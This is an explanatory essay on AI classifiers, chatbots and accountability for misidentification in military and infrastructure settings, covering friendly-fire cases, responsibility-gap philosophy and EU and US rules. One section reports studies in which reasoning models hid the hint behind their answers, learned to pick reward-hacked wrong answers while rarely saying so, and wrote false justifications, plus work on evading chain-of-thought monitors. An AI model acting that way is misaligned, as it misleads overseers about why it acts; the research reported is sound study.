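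Gu and colleagues (2025) built *RADAR*, a benchmark (unrelated to radar) that tests how well models handle faulty data. It contains 2,980 pairs of tables and questions. Some tables have missing values, bad values, outliers, inconsistent formats or entries that contradict each other, such as an event that ends before it starts. A good analyst would notice the fault and correct or exclude the entry before calculating. Leading models did reasonably well on clean tables but much worse on faulty ones.

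The testing with faulty tables is the most relevant to the warships, where a missing IFF reply could mean either an enemy or a broken receiver. None of the experiments involved intruders, missiles or a decision to act, and the models tested are older than those now in use. The results show possible weaknesses but do not give an error rate for a current chatbot connected to fence sensors.

### When stated reasons are not the real ones

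An official who doubted the cargo report could have asked the chatbot to justify its answer. The chatbot would almost certainly have given a coherent explanation, but the explanation might not have matched how the model reached the answer.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). The study used models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen and colleagues gave them multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change. They then checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it:

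faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all switched answers

The researchers also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was often longer than faithful reasoning, so a detailed justification isn't necessarily an honest one.

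In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings where wrong answers earned a reward if they matched a hint. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Sometimes they wrote false arguments for the wrong answer instead.

A second Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues), compared a model's explanation with its internal calculations. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was not the calculation it had used.

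Later work suggests that written reasoning is more informative on difficult tasks. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, so its written reasoning may be only a rationalization. If the task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, the model has to write some of them down, and a reader can check them. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning generally made a model's behaviour easier to predict. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding about length because the two studies measured different things, and long reasoning can reveal a good deal while still leaving out the hint that decided the answer.

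The usefulness of a stated reason therefore depends on the question. The model may need only one step to match a manifest entry against a list of nuclear components, in which case its justification could easily be a rationalization. The hint experiments suggest that a better test is to ask the question again without the signals intelligence, then without the name of the ship or the country it came from. If the chatbot no longer called the cargo "nuclear" once the word "Chinese" was removed, officials would learn that its answer had depended on that word, which its own explanation might have left out. Like the attribution tests that hide part of a radar image, this test shows what the answer depended on but not whether it was true.

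### Guessing instead of declining to answer

The chatbot could also have said that the manifest did not contain enough information. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind such answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and other features switch them off when the model recognizes a name. If it recognizes the name but lacks the facts, it may give a false answer.

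Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the usual way of scoring models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose taking away t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a stated confidence threshold. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right, the expected score is

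p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. This has the same structure as the rule for acting on an alarm.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess when they do not know the answer. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

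This rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses wrongly on a share g of the rest,

share of its answers that are wrong = (1 − k) × g ÷ (k + (1 − k) × g)

The table applies three made-up guessing rates to two made-up sets of questions, an easier one where k is 60% and a harder one where k is 20%.

| Guessing rate | Wrong answers, easier questions | Wrong answers, harder questions |
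|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 71% |
| 30% | 17% | 55% |
| 5% | 3% | 17% |

Even when a model rarely guesses, one in six of its answers can be wrong if it knows little about the subject. A user who sees only the answers can't tell whether the questions were easy or hard for the model.

Artificial Analysis tests models on factual questions, not sensor readings or cargo lists, so its rates do not measure how likely the analyst's chatbot was to guess. Measuring that would require giving the same chatbot manifests from ships that inspectors later searched, then counting its wrong identifications separately from the times it declined to answer.

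## Why accountability needs an explanation, and of what kind

If troops had boarded the Chinese ship and people had died, someone would have had to answer for it. The analyst might have deserved the blame for trusting a chatbot, or the commanders for setting no common rules on checking its output. To decide between them, investigators would have needed to see the chatbot's output and how much uncertainty it indicated.

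Accountability means that an identifiable person or body has to answer for a decision and bear the consequences. The argument that this requires an explanation of the machine has three steps:

1. To hold someone answerable for a decision, others must know what that person could have known and could have done.
2. When a machine supplied the category, what the person could have known depends on what the machine showed and why it showed it.
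3. Someone must therefore be able to explain the machine's output in terms that other people can assess.

### What people could have known

A government or company can pay for harm without anyone deciding who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without accepting legal liability. The payment did not settle whether Captain Rogers should have fired. Compensation therefore does not require an explanation, but blaming or punishing the right person does.

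"Could have known" also has to include what people had a duty to find out. Otherwise an officer could escape blame by never looking at the screen.

We often need to know what a machine showed to judge its operators, and why it showed it to judge the people who built and deployed it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile. The crew would have been in the same position if a software fault, rather than a broad definition of such missiles, had produced the symbol. The reason for the label matters mainly for judging the people who wrote the definition, tested it and sent it to Kuwait. It matters for judging the crew only if they knew the reason or someone had told them when such labels tend to be wrong.

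Most objections are to the last step, that someone must be able to explain the output.

### Is a good test record enough?

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, relying on evidence that it was effective. By the same reasoning, a classifier that has passed demanding tests is safer than an untested one with a convincing explanation.

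A reliability figure can measure how safe a system is, but it can leave out the facts that determine blame. Suppose two missile batteries each misclassify one friendly aircraft in 10,000. The errors at the first are random, while those at the second all involve jets that descend toward the battery with broken IFF equipment. One friendly flight in 10,000 fits that description, and the computer misclassifies every one. Both batteries are 99.99% reliable, but a short warning to the crew could prevent most of the errors at the second. Anyone who knew about the pattern and said nothing shares the blame for those errors, but nobody could discover the pattern from the reliability figure alone.

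Test results are still part of what officials must provide. An officer can use them to justify putting a classifier into service if the tests resembled the conditions of use, but tests of fence sensors often did not.

### Can people explain themselves any better?

People are not very good at explaining their own decisions either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it is a double standard to demand more from machines than from people.

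This is a good argument against requiring a complete account of a network's calculations. But investigators check people's accounts of their reasons against other evidence. The crewman on the Vincennes who reported a descent seems to have believed it, and the ship's tapes showed he was wrong. Investigators can check a program in much the same way, without tracing every connection in the network, by establishing what evidence it had and which changes to that evidence would have changed the label.

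One reason to be stricter with machines is that a flaw in a program affects every battery that runs it, whereas an officer's bad habit affects only one ship.

### Are records enough?

Another objection is that good records make explanations unnecessary. In the Tempe crash, a timed list of the categories Uber's software assigned to Elaine Herzberg was enough to reveal that the software kept discarding its record of her movement, but the list did not show why it assigned those categories.

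A record is enough if other people can use it to rerun the decision. If investigators have the original readings and the exact version of the software, they can change one input at a time and see when the label changes. This method is more reliable than a heat map, and it works even if nobody asked for an explanation at the time.

Storing the readings from a fence sensor costs little. DUPLE, a method for fibre cables on fences, uses 150,000 samples for each three-second recording. At two bytes per sample, that is 300 kilobytes, so 865 alarms would take up about 260 megabytes. But a system that saves readings only when it raises an alarm has no readings from the intrusions it misses. Saving everything from one cable would take about 8.6 gigabytes a day, which a power station could still afford.

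The objection changes the argument's conclusion. A fence alarm does not need to come with an explanation each time it goes off, but its owner should keep enough data for someone to work one out later.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that certain machines leave nobody to blame, however good the records are. In *The Responsibility Gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning in use can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and it would be unfair to blame either of them for any harm that results. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so it would have to deal with harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

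Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and considers who could be responsible:

- The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose the wrong targets, and they did not control what it learned.
- The commander who sent it did not choose the target.
- The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

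Sparrow believes that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that commanders do have control because they decide whether to send the weapon at all, and that this power can make them responsible for what follows. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate its design. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that people's ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to deal with new technology.

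Himmelreich's reply is persuasive for most sensor classifiers. A commander may not know which aircraft a battery will misidentify, but can know that it will misidentify some, and choosing to take that risk is a decision like any other. The reply is less persuasive if nobody told the commander how often the battery errs, or in what conditions, because responsibility then shifts to whoever had the test results.

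Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning, whereas the Patriot computer applied limits that people had written. Responsibility was hard to assign in the Patriot case because so many people had contributed to the airmen's deaths, from those who wrote the broad definition to those who planned the return routes. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, calls this "the problem of many hands". Each person can say that the airmen would have lived if somebody else had done better. An explanation helps by showing which contributions made a difference.

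*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes several gaps, including the lack of a person who deserves blame and the lack of officials who answer to the public. An institution can fill one without filling the other. For example, the US Navy said it had taken action against the operators involved in the Gettysburg shootdown, but it would not publish the results.

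### When the operator takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a different failure, in which people blame a human who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. Much of the blame went to the operators, although nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position.

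Rafaela Vasquez, the only person convicted over the death in Tempe, fits the description in part. Uber's failings contributed to the crash, but she was not merely a convenient person to blame, because she could have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road.

Explanations can make this problem worse. Suppose a missile battery displays three reasons beside every label, and the crew has ten seconds to act. After a mistaken launch, the manufacturer and others involved can say in their defence that the crew had the reasons in front of it and should have noticed the error, even if the display did nothing to help the crew.

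One protection is the "substitution test", which James Reason describes in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). Investigators consider whether another person with the same training would have acted differently in the same situation. For a missile battery, the army could give 20 trained crews the same screen and the same ten seconds in a simulator. If 18 of them fire, punishing the original crew will not prevent the next mistake, and the inquiry should concentrate on the screen and the training. The test can clear an individual without showing that the decision was right, because a whole army can train its crews badly.

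### Three audiences for an explanation

An operator has only seconds to read an explanation. At about 240 words a minute, ten seconds is enough to read 40 words, with no time left to think about them. The Patriot crew might have benefited from an eleven-word message such as "Descending toward you. No IFF reply. Mode 1 codes not loaded." The last five words show that the missing reply is weaker evidence than it looks. Operators mostly need to know what evidence is missing, whether the equipment is working and what they could still check. Knowing how much weight the computer gave to speed and height is of little use to them at that moment.

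An investigator has months to work and needs far more information. Besides examining the readings and the software, they have to know who set the threshold, what the tests found, who read the results and what people said to one another before the decision. Some of this isn't stored on any computer. The investigator should also be independent of the people who built the system, unlike one deputy head of the Soviet commission on the 1983 false alarm.

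An injured person, or the family of someone who died, may not need most of these details. They are owed an account of what happened, whether a machine's label played a part, who made the decision and why. It must be specific enough for them to dispute. Iran told the families of those killed on Flight 752 that the launcher was misaligned, but not how the operator judged the aircraft to be a threat.

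These accounts can differ in length and detail, but they should not contradict one another or leave out an important cause. The Navy's public summary of the Gettysburg shootdown, for example, left out the faulty IFF.

Armed forces have reason to keep certain details from the public, since an enemy who knows how a battery recognizes friendly aircraft could try to imitate those aircraft. But this is not a reason to withhold the details from an independent inquiry, and it is a poor reason for concealing who made a decision.

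### Three jets over Kuwait

At about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the region, said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

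The phrase "air defences" suggested missiles fired from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that, a day later, people familiar with the incident said this was no longer the leading theory and they suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single pilot fired three missiles. A source told the Journal that Kuwaiti forces were already on edge when their radar detected the jets flying toward them. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. Anyone who assigned blame on the first day would probably have blamed a missile battery crew that may have had no part in the shootdown.

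The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) lists what remains unclear, including which IFF modes the aircraft used, whether they shared a data link, how well the two countries had coordinated their defences, and what rules the pilot had for opening fire. The video appears to show an attack from close enough that the pilot could probably have recognized an F-15E by sight. The Aviationist considers a mistake possible but does not rule out a deliberate act.

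The missing facts determine who should answer for the shootdown:

| What a full account might show | Who would have the most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The F-15Es were not sending IFF replies | The American crews, or those who maintained the equipment and planned the flight |
| The F-15Es replied, but the Kuwaiti jet could not read the replies | The planners in both countries |
| A controller or a computer told the pilot that the jets were hostile | The controller, or the people who designed and tested the computer's rules |
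| The pilot never checked IFF or looked closely | The pilot, and perhaps those who trained the pilot |

More than one of these could be true. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot who gets no friendly reply should then identify the aircraft by sight, and that a silent transponder is no reason to attack. If Kuwait had the same rule, an IFF failure would explain the mistake but not fully excuse it.

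There is no public evidence that a computer supplied the wrong label, so a commentary in New Lines Magazine is premature in treating the incident as a warning about AI systems. The point about accountability holds whether or not a computer supplied the label, because outsiders cannot tell whether there was a machine's judgment to explain.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that public information still did not fully explain the misidentification. No findings appear to have come out since. Nine months is not unusually long for a military inquiry. The US Air Force took 11 months to publish its report on a July 2025 accident in which a tanker's refuelling boom broke off (Little, 2026, *KC-46A aircraft accident investigation report released*), and the Navy took about a year in the Gettysburg case. The Kuwait inquiry also involves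 two governments, either of which may prefer to keep its mistakes private.

Governments can release the basic facts much sooner. On 4 December 2026, an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, CENTCOM attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). CENTCOM has said whose mistake it was, but the reasons for it are still under investigation.

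### What EU law requires of a fence alarm

The *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, has rules for all three audiences, although most apply only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk.

Article 12 helps investigators by requiring a system to log events automatically. Other articles require its makers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. For operators, Article 13 requires makers to design the system so that users can interpret its output, and to provide instructions that state its accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the main elements of that decision.

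Articles 12 to 14 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

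These articles cover a fence alarm only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that it counts as AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a simple vibration threshold like the one at Melagiri would probably be exempt, while a neural network would not.

The alarm's classification also depends on the site it protects. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, lists AI for the "physical perimeter protection of electricity infrastructure" as high-risk. This applies only if the authorities have designated the operator as a critical entity. The same alarm around a furniture warehouse would be outside this category.

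The draft is less clear about alarms that only alert a guard. It counts detecting a danger as a safety function, yet it exempts patrol robots in heating plants that can detect things but cannot intervene. A fence alarm resembles both these robots and the draft's example about electricity sites, but the electricity example fits it better.

Older alarms may also be exempt. A system already in use before 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date, or if it is meant for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A private power company could therefore install an alarm in 2026 and run it for years without having to meet Articles 12 to 14.

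Even an alarm that the Act covers might not record enough data for investigators. Article 12 specifies in detail what to record only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the input data behind each match and the people who checked it. For a vibration alarm, the Act requires a log of events relevant to risks and monitoring. A list of times and labels might meet that requirement, but nobody could use it to rerun the decision.

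Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so it does not help someone injured because of the alarm. If a guard at a power station mistakes a lost walker for a saboteur and shoots, the walker has no right to an explanation under it. Lawmakers may have been thinking of systems that control pumps and power grids, whose decisions seldom concern particular people. A fence alarm is different because someone may use force against the person who set it off. If the fence also used face recognition to identify the walker, that part of the system would come under another heading in Annex III, and Article 86 could apply.

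It is also unclear when people can start using the right. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

### The Austrian credit score

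The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (EU Court of Justice, 27 February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment was unfavourable. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the company could say how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

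The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible justification that a chatbot writes afterward would not meet that requirement unless it described what really produced the score. The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A military inquiry could work similarly.

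The ruling would seldom help someone who set off a fence alarm. The GDPR right covers personal data and essentially automatic decisions, but a vibration reading does not normally identify anyone, and a guard usually decides what to do. Article 86 is broader in one respect because it also covers decisions in which a person took part, as the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains.

### Rules for a missile battery

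The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not cover a missile battery, or an alarm that serves only an air base, even if a power station using the same product has to follow the Act.

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, and realistic testing.

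The directive applies to semi-autonomous weapons too, so it would cover a Patriot battery whether the computer fires by itself or waits for the crew. But senior officials do not have to review semi-autonomous weapons before they are developed and used, or supervised autonomous ones that defend staffed bases or ships against sudden attacks. The testing requirement addresses part of what went wrong in 2003, although the Army had tested Patriot before the war and did not act on the results. The directive is also an internal policy, and gives a dead pilot's family no right to an explanation.

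International rules are further away. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block an accord. In KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that existing law makes commanders responsible for the lawful use of force, and that nobody can hold a machine accountable.

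| Rule | Alarm on a power company's fence | Missile battery |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | From December 2027, if it uses AI and the company is a critical entity; older alarms mostly exempt | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, because of the exception for critical infrastructure | No |
| GDPR, as in the Austrian case | Rarely | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, if it is American |
| Possible UN accord | No | Perhaps, if it can fire without approval |

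The last row depends on what the drafters include. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes autonomous weapons as systems that use sensor data, such as radar signatures, to find a target and fire without a human operator's approval. Under that definition, an accord would cover a battery in a fully automatic mode but not one whose crew approves each launch. It would not have applied to the Vincennes, the Tornado, Flight 752 or the Gettysburg, because people decided to fire each time. To cover such cases, the accord would also have to regulate the labels that crews rely on, for example by requiring armed forces to keep the sensor readings behind those labels and give them to an independent inquiry.
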